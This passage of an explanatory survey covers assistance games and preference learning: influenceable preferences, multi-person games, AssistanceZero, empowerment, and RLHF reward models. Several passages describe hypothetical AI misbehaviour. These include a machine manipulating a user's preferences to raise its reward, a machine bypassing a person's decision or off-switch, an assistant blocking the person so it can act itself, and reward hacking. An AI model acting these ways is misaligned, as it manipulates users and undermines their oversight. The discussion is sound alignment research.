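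The assistance games described so far exclude this problem by keeping θ, the person's preferences, fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets θ change in response to what the machine does. In its main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but they turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the machine shows them at every step, the ratings Bob gives along the way total −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A machine that maximizes this total should therefore convert Bob if it has at least three steps.

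The original Bob would want the machine never to show conspiracy theories, even to a Bob who had come to like them, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them. No policy is best by both standards, and mathematics alone can't settle which Bob is right. Many people would side with the later preferences if the same numbers applied to a teacher introducing a reluctant pupil to classical music.

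Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for such a machine and found problems with all of them:

| Preferences that the machine serves | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the person has at the start | The person may be unable to change their mind |
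| Those the person would have had without the machine | The machine has no reason to help people improve on them |
| Those at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | The machine may be able to do very little |
| Those at each moment, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays immediately, and the machine is less capable |
| One set that the designers choose | The designers have to know which set is right |
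| All possible sets, none of which may prefer having no machine | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Serving a person's initial preferences can make the person miserable, even though it may seem like the safest choice. Derek dreams of becoming a poet but would hate being one. A machine that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, even though he now rates every step at −10.

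Designers can't solve the problem by changing how far ahead the machine plans, either. A machine that looks one step ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, but it will show people clickbait, which gets a click now and loses their trust later. A machine that plans further ahead avoids the clickbait but has time to benefit from converting Bob.

One reply is that people also have preferences about how they change, and a machine can learn these too. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If the assistant's model includes Alice's wish not to drift back into old habits, the assistant has a reason not to talk her out of her worries about her health. But the model still does not determine what the assistant should do when she changes her mind, because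 she may sincerely think the rule was a mistake.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that this choice cannot be avoided. Comparing people with how they would have developed without the machine is a reasonable way to limit manipulation, but it does little to help someone who is already becoming addicted. Designers therefore have to state which changes they count as improvements, so that others can examine and dispute them. They also need ways to measure how a system's questions, layout and feedback affect what people later want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a personal assistant can go wrong without manipulating anyone, by treating the preferences it infers today as a permanent target while its user and society change.

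*Constructive Alignment* proposes making these requirements stricter as a system's influence grows. By that standard, a program that sorts photographs needs little of this care, and a chatbot that someone confides in every day needs a great deal.

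## Are preferences the right target, and whose should count?

Russell's first principle is that a machine should satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. This is hard to apply when the machine influences what people want, and harder still if they never had a settled preference. Some critics conclude that designers need a different target. Others accept preferences as the target but ask what a machine should do when people's preferences conflict.

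### Four assumptions about preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) attribute four assumptions to most alignment research, including work on assistance games and *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model on a learned score of what people prefer.

1. People choose roughly as if they were maximising a utility function.
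2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, so designers should build and analyse AI systems on that basis.
3. A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
4. A system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learned rewards can work for narrow jobs such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. Their objections concern systems that help people across many parts of life.

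They challenge the first assumption by arguing that people construct preferences from reasons and values. Someone who picks one film over another may want comedy, artistry or an early night. Each reason would point to a different book, so a machine that records only the choice of film can't tell which book to recommend. Values that extend over time are also hard to capture with step-by-step rewards. Whether it is right to hand over money today may depend on a promise made last week, and the reward function can't account for that promise unless the machine's description of today includes it.

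A utility function also ranks every pair of options, which people may be unable to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democracy where one risks severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option, yet not value them equally. If they did value them equally, a small pay rise in the democracy would make them prefer it, and it may well not. Preferences with gaps like this are called *incomplete*.

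Decision theorists have argued that such gaps are irrational because other people can exploit them. A person might prefer the democracy with slightly better pay (A+) to the same democracy without it (A), but be unable to rank either against the secure country (B). They might then swap A+ for B and B for A, ending up worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. Rational agents therefore don't have to have complete preferences or maximise expected utility, which undermines the second assumption.

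They argue that the third assumption fails because preferences change and depend on context and on other people. *Constructive Alignment* adds that preferences exist at several levels, from passing wishes to long-term commitments, and that it is unclear which level a machine should obey. For example, when Alice asks her assistant to refuse her requests for fast food and later asks for some anyway, her passing wish conflicts with her longer-term commitment.

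### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would. Such an assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. If two options are incomparable, it helps the person make an informed choice without deciding which is better. It leaves room for people's values to develop, and it refuses to harm others.

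People who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, and their personal wishes have little influence on the ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore see the ratings as evidence about a standard, even though developers describe them as preferences.

The proposal explains better than a bare utility function why an assistant should refuse some requests. But it doesn't entirely replace Russell's approach, because a good assistant still has to learn what each user wants, and an assistance game is one way to do that. The standards are also much less precise than a reward function. "Respect the person's values" doesn't settle whether Alice gets her fast food, and nobody can prove a theorem about deference from it without first specifying what it requires.

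### Does a person have a utility function at all?

A machine in an assistance game is uncertain which utility function a person has, but it assumes that the person has one. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that the machine therefore cannot represent the possibility that the person has none. Adding more utility functions to the machine's prior would not help if the person has none.

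Spizzirri relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On this view there are no correct weights for a machine to discover. Spizzirri adds that facts about what people choose cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do, and that AI changes the meaning of the values it is supposed to follow. For example, "consent" might mean explicit approval when designers train an assistant, but years later users may approve things only because the assistant has cultivated their trust.

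Spizzirri considers Russell's approach an improvement on fixed objectives because the machine stays open to correction, but says that it still fixes in advance the form that values take. The alternative would be a system whose values and underlying concepts keep developing through its dealings with people. Spizzirri acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether this is achievable. Such a system might also revise its concepts of right and wrong badly, which would raise the problem that Russell wants to avoid.

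Russell's side could respond by having the machine represent a person with several utility functions, one for each value, instead of a single one. The machine would then treat one option as better than another only if it scored higher on all of them. This leaves open whether the machine would still defer to the person.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* first shows what goes wrong if designers ignore the problem. Suppose a new job would improve someone's income by 3 but make her family life worse by 2. If she must answer yes or no, she weights income by w and family life by 1 − w, so the job is worth 3w − 2(1 − w), or 5w − 2. She says yes when w is above 0.4. If w varies with her mood, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, she says yes about 84 per cent of the time and no the other 16 per cent.

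A machine that assumes she has a single utility function will treat every refusal as a mistake, because the job is worth 0.5 at her average weight. If it is certain of that figure, it expects 0.5 from accepting the job on her behalf and only 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42 from waiting for her decision. It will therefore bypass her, even though her apparent mistakes arose only because someone made her choose between things she could not compare. The paper notes that developers usually collect preference data for language models in this way, without letting people answer that two options are incomparable.

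Now suppose she can give that answer, and keeps her current job unless the new one is better in both respects. If the machine accepts the job for her, her income rises by 3 and her family life falls by 2, while waiting leaves both unchanged. Neither result is better in both respects, so the machine no longer has a clear reason to bypass her. According to the paper, deferring to a rational human is never *dominated*, meaning no other move is better by every one of the person's utility functions.

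This is weaker than the original off-switch theorem. The machine may choose any undominated move, and acting without asking may be undominated too. The guarantee also depends on judging each possible case separately. Suppose the machine thinks the job is equally likely to bring (3, −2) or (−1, 4). She would turn down either, so waiting gives (0, 0), but acting gives (1, 1) on average, which is better in both respects. A machine that compared averages would act without asking her.

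Spizzirri also objects that a machine with several utility functions still has to choose an action. It must weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, which would be impractical on a large scale. But the machine needs to ask only when the options are incomparable and the choice matters, and Russell wants it to ask in those cases.

Russell's side can best answer by pointing to the stakes. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, which includes an exchange with Russell, contains the argument that the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma, and that machines could resolve most real dilemmas wrongly without causing a catastrophe. Incomplete preferences still rank many options. Someone who can't compare liberty with security can easily rank both above extinction, and a machine that learned only such clear rankings would avoid the worst outcomes. This is a good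 reply if the aim is to prevent disaster, but it gives less support to the wider aim of Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which is to build machines that respond to human values and needs "whatever they are".

### When several people share a machine

The forum post *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* describes a household robot that can't always please everyone it serves: two parents, an impulsive teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease.

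*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, including Russell, 2020) extends Russell's model to more than one person. Each person has a private reward function, and the machine tries to maximise some combination of these rewards, such as their sum or the reward of the worst-off person. Unlike in the original game, each person cares about their own reward rather than the combined one, so people may gain by misleading the machine.

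Suppose one person wants a room at 20 degrees, another wants 24, and the thermostat sets the temperature to the average of what they report. If both are honest, it sets 22. But if the second person reports 28, the average is 24, which is what they want. The first person can then report 12 to bring the average back to 20. If the thermostat accepts only reports between 10 and 30, the two end up reporting 10 and 30, and the first person gets the temperature they want because 20 happens to be midway between the limits.

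A cleverer formula cannot solve the general problem. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if people may have any preferences, a rule that involves no chance can make honesty everyone's best policy only by limiting the possible outcomes to two or letting one person decide. The theorem is about voting, but a machine that turns people's behaviour into a decision is in effect counting votes. Fickinger and colleagues show that the theorem applies whenever people care much more about what the machine will do later than about the behaviour it learns from. Rules that use chance only partly avoid this limit, because to make honesty everyone's best policy they must be random mixtures of two-outcome rules and rules under which one person chooses.

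They also tested a standard learning method in a small simulated grid. Two people each showed the machine a route, and it inferred one reward function from both. The second person did best by showing the route they really preferred when the two had similar tastes, but could do better with a misleading route when their tastes were very different.

Restricting the problem can remove the incentive to misreport preferences. Suppose three people share a room and each is less happy the further the temperature is from their ideal. The machine can ask for their ideals and choose the middle one. If the ideals are 20, 24 and 25 degrees, it sets 24, and the person who wants 25 gains nothing by asking for 30. But this method ignores how strongly people feel. Someone who becomes ill at 24 degrees counts for no more than someone who feels slightly cold.

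Fickinger and colleagues suggest making people live with what they demonstrate. Suppose the person who wants 24 degrees must first spend a trial period at whatever temperature they report, and the other person honestly reports 20. Suppose also that discomfort is the square of the distance from a person's ideal temperature. If the trial lasts as long as the period that follows, the best report is 24.8, and the machine sets 22.4. The trial has reduced the exaggeration from 4 degrees to 0.8. If the thermostat moves in whole degrees, an honest report is best once the trial is more than 1.75 times as long as the later period. Fickinger and colleagues prove a similar result for voting, where the necessary length depends on the gap between a person's favourite option and the next best. But a long trial delays the help people wanted from the machine.

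Even honest people can give the machine too little information. Suppose two people each value option A at 0.51 and option B at 0.49, and a third values A at 0 and B at 1. If the machine is given only each person's first choice, A wins by two to one, even though B's total value is 1.98 and A's is only 1.02.

### Adding up everyone's preferences

Russell told Noema that plural values are "far from impossible to handle", and gave as a starting point an AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. In *Human Compatible* he draws on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person and the machine maximise expected utility, that they all agree on the probabilities, and that the machine prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. The machine must then maximise a weighted sum:

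U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that someone who might turn out to be anyone in society would want them.

Weighting people equally means little without a common scale for their utilities, however, and their choices do not provide one. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten changes none of their decisions. In the thermostat example, minimising the sum of squared discomforts gives 22 degrees, but about 23.6 if the second person's discomfort counts ten times as much. How consistently someone chooses does not reveal how much they care either, because people who make fewer mistakes also choose more consistently.

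Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise this difficulty and add two practical ones. No computer could work out the best plan for all of humanity, and no company or government has an incentive to build a machine that serves everyone impartially. Russell illustrates the incentive problem with a household robot that few customers would buy, because it refuses to cook its tired owner's dinner when people abroad need its help more. But a robot that served only its owner would harm strangers for the owner's convenience.

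Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that people negotiate limits instead. An assistant could serve its owner as long as it did not harm others, and copyright holders could veto the use of their work even if most users would enjoy the result. People who disagree about how to rank every outcome may still agree on such rules. Where they can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the rules people would agree to. A machine would then have to predict a hypothetical agreement, which is at least as hard as inferring preferences that people already have.

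### Malice, envy and people not yet born

Some people want others to suffer. If 100 spectators would each gain 1 unit of utility from a humiliation and the victim would lose 50, the total is +50, so maximising the sum means humiliating the victim. Russell follows Harsanyi in excluding such preferences. In *Human Compatible* he writes a person's utility as their own welfare plus a multiple of someone else's. The multiple is positive for people who care about the other person and negative for those who wish them harm, and he suggests that machines treat negative multiples as zero. The spectators' gains from the humiliation are then excluded, and the total is −50.

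Envy and pride are harder to exclude. If someone enjoys a new car partly because it is better than the neighbour's, then in the formula they are also better off when the neighbour is worse off. Russell does not settle how machines should treat these feelings, which account for much ordinary satisfaction. A machine would also have to distinguish malice from a wish to see a criminal punished.

This exclusion is awkward for Russell's first principle, because the designers are deciding that some preferences should not count, and they cannot get that decision from the preferences themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point about expected utility theory, which explains how to satisfy preferences but not which ones are acceptable. Their case is stronger than Russell's here, because his machine needs a moral standard from outside people's preferences.

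Applying the standard also requires judging who is asking. Conitzer's *Conceptual Research on AI Safety* describes a result by Ida Mattsson and colleagues showing that an assistant that gives everyone the same advice cannot help well-meaning people as much as possible without also helping malicious people as much as possible. For example, a full answer to someone who asks how a coworker might try to upset them would also tell a malicious person how to upset a coworker.

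Russell's third principle makes human behaviour the source of evidence about people's preferences, but future people have not done anything yet. A machine could assume they will resemble people today, or count them only as far as living people care about them, which might be very little.

Machines may also affect how many people there will be. Ten billion people with a welfare of 8 each have a total welfare of 80 billion, while 100 billion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of 100 billion. Maximising total welfare favours the larger, worse-off population, a result the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising average welfare avoids it, but implies that adding happy people makes the world worse whenever they are slightly less happy than everyone else. *Human Compatible* discusses the problem without resolving it. Negotiated standards don't resolve it either,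 because future people can't take part in the negotiations.

### What ants could ask of humans

All these proposals assume that a machine can learn something useful about its options from people's reactions. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, doubts that this would hold for a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond ants. He assumes for the sake of argument that alignment is technically possible, and imagines humans who serve ants according to the ants' own concepts.

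In one story the humans build bridges and spear anteaters but never study disease, so a fungus destroys the colonies. In another they enjoy killing anteaters, so they set up farms to breed more of them. If the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise, they can lead infected ants away from the colony but cannot develop an antifungal.

The last story is closest to Russell's proposal. A council studies the ants to work out what they would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer questions whether there is any fact about what ants would want, since an ant that could understand the question would be a very different creature. The council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure, but then it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

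The comparison is a weaker objection when the machine's options affect things people already understand. Ants avoid dying, so humans who learned from their behaviour would have good reason to develop the antifungal, even though no ant could understand how it worked. Patients likewise accept operations they could not perform. Preferences are a poorer guide when the people who hold them can't understand the outcome itself. Conitzer's slides compare this to asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show that it wants dinner, but even after the move it won't know what the alternative was.

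This also weakens the case for deference, because a machine gains nothing by letting people veto its plans if they can't tell the good ones from the bad.

Conitzer considers the possibility that the gap will be much smaller, so that people could still judge a machine's plans with enough effort and help, but sees no grounds for confidence in this, because people still have a poor intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century of study. A machine could also avoid any plan whose results people cannot evaluate. That would keep their judgement relevant, but they would miss any benefits they cannot imagine.

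## Can assistance games be solved in practice?

In everyday tasks such as cooking a meal or building a house, people can usually tell whether a robot has done the right thing, even if they could never judge the plans of a vastly superior machine. The main obstacle to using assistance games for these tasks has been computation. For years researchers could solve only very small games, but in 2025 a Berkeley group trained an assistant that helped real people with a much larger task.

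### Why the games are hard to compute

An assistant can't observe its goal, so it has to plan over its beliefs about that goal. For each action the person might take next, it must work out how its posterior would change, what it should do then, and how the person would respond.

The person's actions also have no fixed meaning. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) describes a person and a robot who cook together without talking. The person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. In the best solution, someone who wants soup starts with the tomatoes, and someone who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Doing nothing signals a sandwich only because the robot knows that a person who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. To interpret an action, the robot must know what the person would have done under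 every other goal, and the person must know how the robot will interpret an action before choosing it.

The direct approach is to consider every rule that assigns one of the person's actions to each possible goal. With k actions and m goals, there are kᵐ such rules. If the person has three actions and each goal is a recipe, there are 9 rules for two recipes, 729 for six and about 3.5 billion for twenty.

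Malik and colleagues avoided this list. Their planner works backwards from the end of the game, so at each step it has already computed how the robot will respond to each of the person's actions. Since the person knows the goal, the planner can calculate the person's best action for each goal separately and ignore all the other rules. In games with two ingredients, the older exact method took 395 seconds to solve a game with three recipes and ran out of memory at four, while the new method solved one with six in 0.3 seconds.

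These kitchens are now mainly of historical interest, but one result still matters. In simulated games with four recipes, the human and robot made the right meal more than 90 per cent of the time when the human chose actions that taught the robot. Success fell to about 70 per cent when the human acted as if alone, and to about 40 per cent if the human also made mistakes.

### AssistanceZero

*AssistanceZero* (2025) uses a task based on the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types (counting air). The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint, but the assistant does not. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. Both players receive +1 for each correct change to the grid and −1 for each incorrect one.

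The researchers first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of learning by trial and error, and it failed. If the assistant guesses the right block with probability p, placing it gains p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Early in training most guesses are wrong. At p = 0.3, each block placed loses 0.4 on average, so the assistant learns to build almost nothing.

PPO did slightly better when the assistant was rewarded only for its own blocks and given extra encouragement to place correct ones. But the researchers warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

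Their own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. It extends the game-playing program AlphaZero, whose search needs to know the reward and the next position after each move. Here both depend on the hidden goal, so the new program's neural network makes four predictions from everything that has happened so far:

- which of the assistant's actions look promising
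- how much reward is still to come
- which type of block belongs at each location
- what the person will do next

The search tries a promising action, draws a likely human action from the network's prediction, and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted goals. It then repeats this from the resulting situation. After many simulations, the assistant favours the actions the search chose most often. Training adjusts the network so that its outputs match the search's choices, the rewards that followed, the real blueprint and the person's actions.

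The network assigns probabilities to ten block types at each of 1,100 locations, so it needs only 11,000 numbers and doesn't have to list 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. These probabilities are enough to estimate the rewards because the rewards add up block by block. A computer program is a harder kind of goal, since one wrong line can make all the others useless.

The researchers tested the assistants on houses that were not in the training data, with a simulated person:

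| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The trained network did equally well without the search, so its advantage comes from how it learned rather than from extra computation during use. When the researchers removed the network's memory of earlier steps, the assistant became useless.

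### Simulated people and real ones

An assistant needs far more practice than real people could provide, so it trains with a model of a person. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several such models with the recordings. Models that maximised reward finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. Models that only imitated the recordings were too slow. Models that combined imitation with planning matched people best. Assistants trained with the reward-maximising models performed worst, which is a practical reason to take seriously the earlier warnings about faulty models of people.

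The researchers then compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by methods similar to those used for language models. They trained this second assistant to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, and then to imitate an expert human helper. With the best simulated person, it reduced the person's building actions only from 245 to 241, while AssistanceZero reduced them to 179.

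Sixteen people then took part in a study. After a practice round, each built the same house alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

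This is good evidence that an assistance game can produce a useful assistant, but weaker evidence that the approach works better than the alternatives, because the imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions of expert help. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with RLHF, partly because raters would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left.

The study also gives a small example of the behaviour Russell wants, in which an assistant treats a correction as evidence about the goal. When the assistant built walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others.

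### Learning together over many rounds

AssistanceZero trains the assistant against a fixed model of the person, and there is no proof that the result is close to the best possible. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2026) give such a proof for a simpler game in which both players learn. In each of T rounds, the person sees their own preference and acts, the assistant responds, and both see a reward between 0 and 1. Seeing the reward makes the assistant's task easier than in the original game, where the reward is hidden.

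If both players follow the paper's algorithms, their expected total reward is at least

(1 − 1/e) × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4))

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 63 per cent. Since T grows faster than T^(3/4), the average shortfall per round approaches zero. If the players agree in advance on a code for announcing changes of policy, the total shortfall grows about as fast as √T, which is the best possible rate.

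The guarantee stops at 63 per cent because the best combination of responses is hard to find. Suppose a person has two buttons and six possible preferences, and the assistant must assign a response to each button. Response A satisfies preferences 1 to 4, response B satisfies 1, 2 and 5, and response C satisfies 3, 4 and 6. A looks like the best first choice because it satisfies the most preferences, but the second button can then add only one more, for a total of five. B and C together satisfy all six. With many buttons and responses, finding the best combination becomes a well-known hard problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor than 1 − 1/e unless RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised methods exist for a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

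The guarantee may also be uninformative for many rounds. The shortfall is multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of actions, about 100 if each player has ten. Ignoring logarithms and unknown constants, 100 × T^(3/4) is less than T only after 100 million rounds. With a shared code, that number falls to about 40,000. The algorithms may do much better in practice, and the paper says that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

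Two other assumptions limit how well the result applies to real users. The first is that the person follows a prescribed learning algorithm, which few people would do. The second is that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, though preferences may change from round to round. If an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier rounds, the players may never learn to cooperate well. With nine signals for ten preferences, the adversary can limit them to succeeding half the time, even though some fixed code would have succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time. The guarantee therefore does not cover an assistant that changes what its user wants, as a recommendation system might.

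### Settling the goal in one round

Some games need far fewer rounds. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, a robot that expected to be taught needed to see only one action to learn the goal. Their algorithm first models a person who works alone, then a robot that learns from that person, then a person who anticipates that robot. The real robot interprets actions as if they came from this last person. The algorithm also checks whether every goal has its own signal and whether the person loses nothing by signalling it. If both are true, the calculation is about as fast as it would be if the robot already knew the goal.

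The method requires the imagined robot to make mistakes occasionally. A perfectly consistent robot that strongly expected an L would build one whatever the person did, so the person would have no reason to prefer one signal to another. If the robot sometimes makes mistakes, putting a block at the side makes it slightly more likely to build the other shape, so the person has a reason to put it there.

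That reason can be very weak. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only in simulations with two shapes. Suppose the imagined robot's β, its consistency in choosing, is 1. By their formulas, a real robot that starts with a 25 per cent probability for the other shape will build it after one signal if the person's β is above about 1.7. If it starts at 1 per cent, the person's β has to be above about 270. In that case, someone who wanted an L would gain only 0.017 by signalling correctly, compared with 2 for finishing the right shape, and the robot has to assume that people notice such small differences.

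Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their robot "corrigible" because the person can steer it to any goal on its list, whatever it believed at first. This is a useful kind of control, but the simulations do not include a shutdown command or a goal outside the list.

### Helping without guessing the goal

Another way to avoid the computation is to leave the goal out. *Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions affect what happens later. Formally, it is the mutual information between the person's actions A and a later state S:

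I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Someone who is equally likely to leave a room by any of four doors, each leading somewhere different, has 2 − 0 = 2 bits of empowerment. If only one door opens, they have none. An assistant can increase their empowerment by unlocking doors, without knowing where they want to go.

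*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to tools that complete a programmer's code. When the next stretch of code is easy to predict, writing it gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write it and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. To create training examples, the method uses a language model to score the code in existing programs by probability, and keeps the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces of code have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6. The first three together have a probability of 0.90, and all four have 0.54. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop.

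In a study with 18 programmers, 14 said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an untrained model that wrote short suggestions. The participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent for the other model, and afterwards deleted less of what they had accepted. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. The participants worked on short programming puzzles, and Ellis and colleagues leave ordinary software for later work. Their measure is also rough, because some code, such as the name of a variable, can be hard to predict without being important.

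A machine that maximised human empowerment might also support safety. A person with a working off switch has more influence over the future than someone without one, so the machine could have a reason to leave the switch alone. A code-completion study cannot test whether it would. Ellis and colleagues describe empowerment as a proxy for the person's reward, and a machine that pursued it too hard might keep someone's options open when they would rather have the job finished. They warn that an assistant trained to empower itself instead would seek power in general.

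Another problem is that giving one person more options can leave someone else with fewer. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes around a grid. In 27 to 96 per cent of the layouts, depending on the conditions, the assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a reference assistant did. More capable assistants did not always do more harm, and the results depended heavily on the assistant's objective. A designer could add the bystander's empowerment to that objective, but would then have to decide how much it should count, which again raises the problem of combining different people's preferences.

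### From block houses to open-ended work

*AssistanceZero* also outlines how to train a language model in an assistance game. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests that the user can't see, so the assistant would be rewarded for fixing bugs the user had not noticed.

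*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested a very similar arrangement. The assistant saw only the conversation, while the judges also saw a summary of what the user wanted. When an ordinary language model role-played the user, training produced no improvement that people could detect. In a study of 283 people, the trained assistant won 51 per cent of comparisons with the untrained one. It won 58 per cent when the simulated user was a model trained on real users' messages. Using a larger model as the simulated user helped only when that model was trained on real messages. On a separate benchmark, training with these simulators had the biggest advantages over role-play in open-ended tasks such as creative writing, with no significant difference in mathematics or programming.

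These gains are modest, and the assistants were small models, but the study suggests that the approach can work in ordinary conversation if the simulated users are realistic. The approach still needs a judge who knows what the user wants. If the judge overrates an answer, training will reward the assistant for similar answers, so the judge can reintroduce errors in the objective.

The experiments provide less evidence about safety than about usefulness, because their settings leave out the hardest problems. In the Minecraft task, every possible goal is an arrangement of ten block types, so the assistant's predictions can't exclude the true one. The blueprint doesn't change, and only one person's wishes count. Participants could correct the assistant by undoing its work, but they had no way to tell it to stop.

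## Are today's language models uncertain about what people want?

Companies build today's chatbots by training a network to predict text and then adjusting it with scores, rather than using assistance games. The two stages treat people's preferences very differently. A finished model can be quite uncertain about what a user means by a request, even though its developers treated those scores as certain.

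### How a model gets its aims

In *pretraining*, developers train a neural network to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. This objective doesn't include serving anyone, but predicting well requires allowing for the different things a writer might want. After "please book a table for", the network gives some probability to "two", some to "four" and some to "tonight". Pretraining therefore produces something like a prior over people's intentions, although the network uses it only to continue the text.

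RLHF then turns this predictor into an assistant, usually in four steps:

1. People write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
3. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
4. The language model practises on new requests, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

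The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If two answers have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Developers adjust the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula for these probabilities is the same as the one for a noisily rational person choosing between two options, so RLHF relies on the same assumption about how people err. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

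### Where the uncertainty disappears

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a short answer to some question and 40 per cent prefer a detailed one. The formula fits these choices if the short answer scores ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher. But the same difference would fit raters who all slightly prefer the short answer and sometimes choose carelessly, so we can't tell from the scores whether people disagree or make mistakes.

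The fourth step exaggerates the difference. With a penalty of weight λ, the ideal result multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/λ). If the two answers start out equally likely and λ is 0.1, the short one ends up about 58 times as likely as the detailed one, so a 60–40 split among people becomes a 98–2 split among answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the general problem that the system treats a trained reward model's predictions as the truth.

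A reward model can get even the average preference wrong. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Siththaranjan and colleagues on raters who differ in ways the reward model can't observe. In that case, the usual training in effect ranks answers by how often people prefer them and ignores how strongly, a voting rule called the Borda count. The reward model can therefore favour medical advice without a warning because nine in ten readers find it slightly better, even if leaving out the warning seriously harms the tenth.

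Some uncertainty remains in the finished model. The model can infer from a conversation whether a user wants a short answer, and it can revise that inference when the user objects. But it learns to ask the user only if asking scores well. A rater who judges one reply at a time sees the delay a question causes but not the better answer it would have led to.

### What written specifications add

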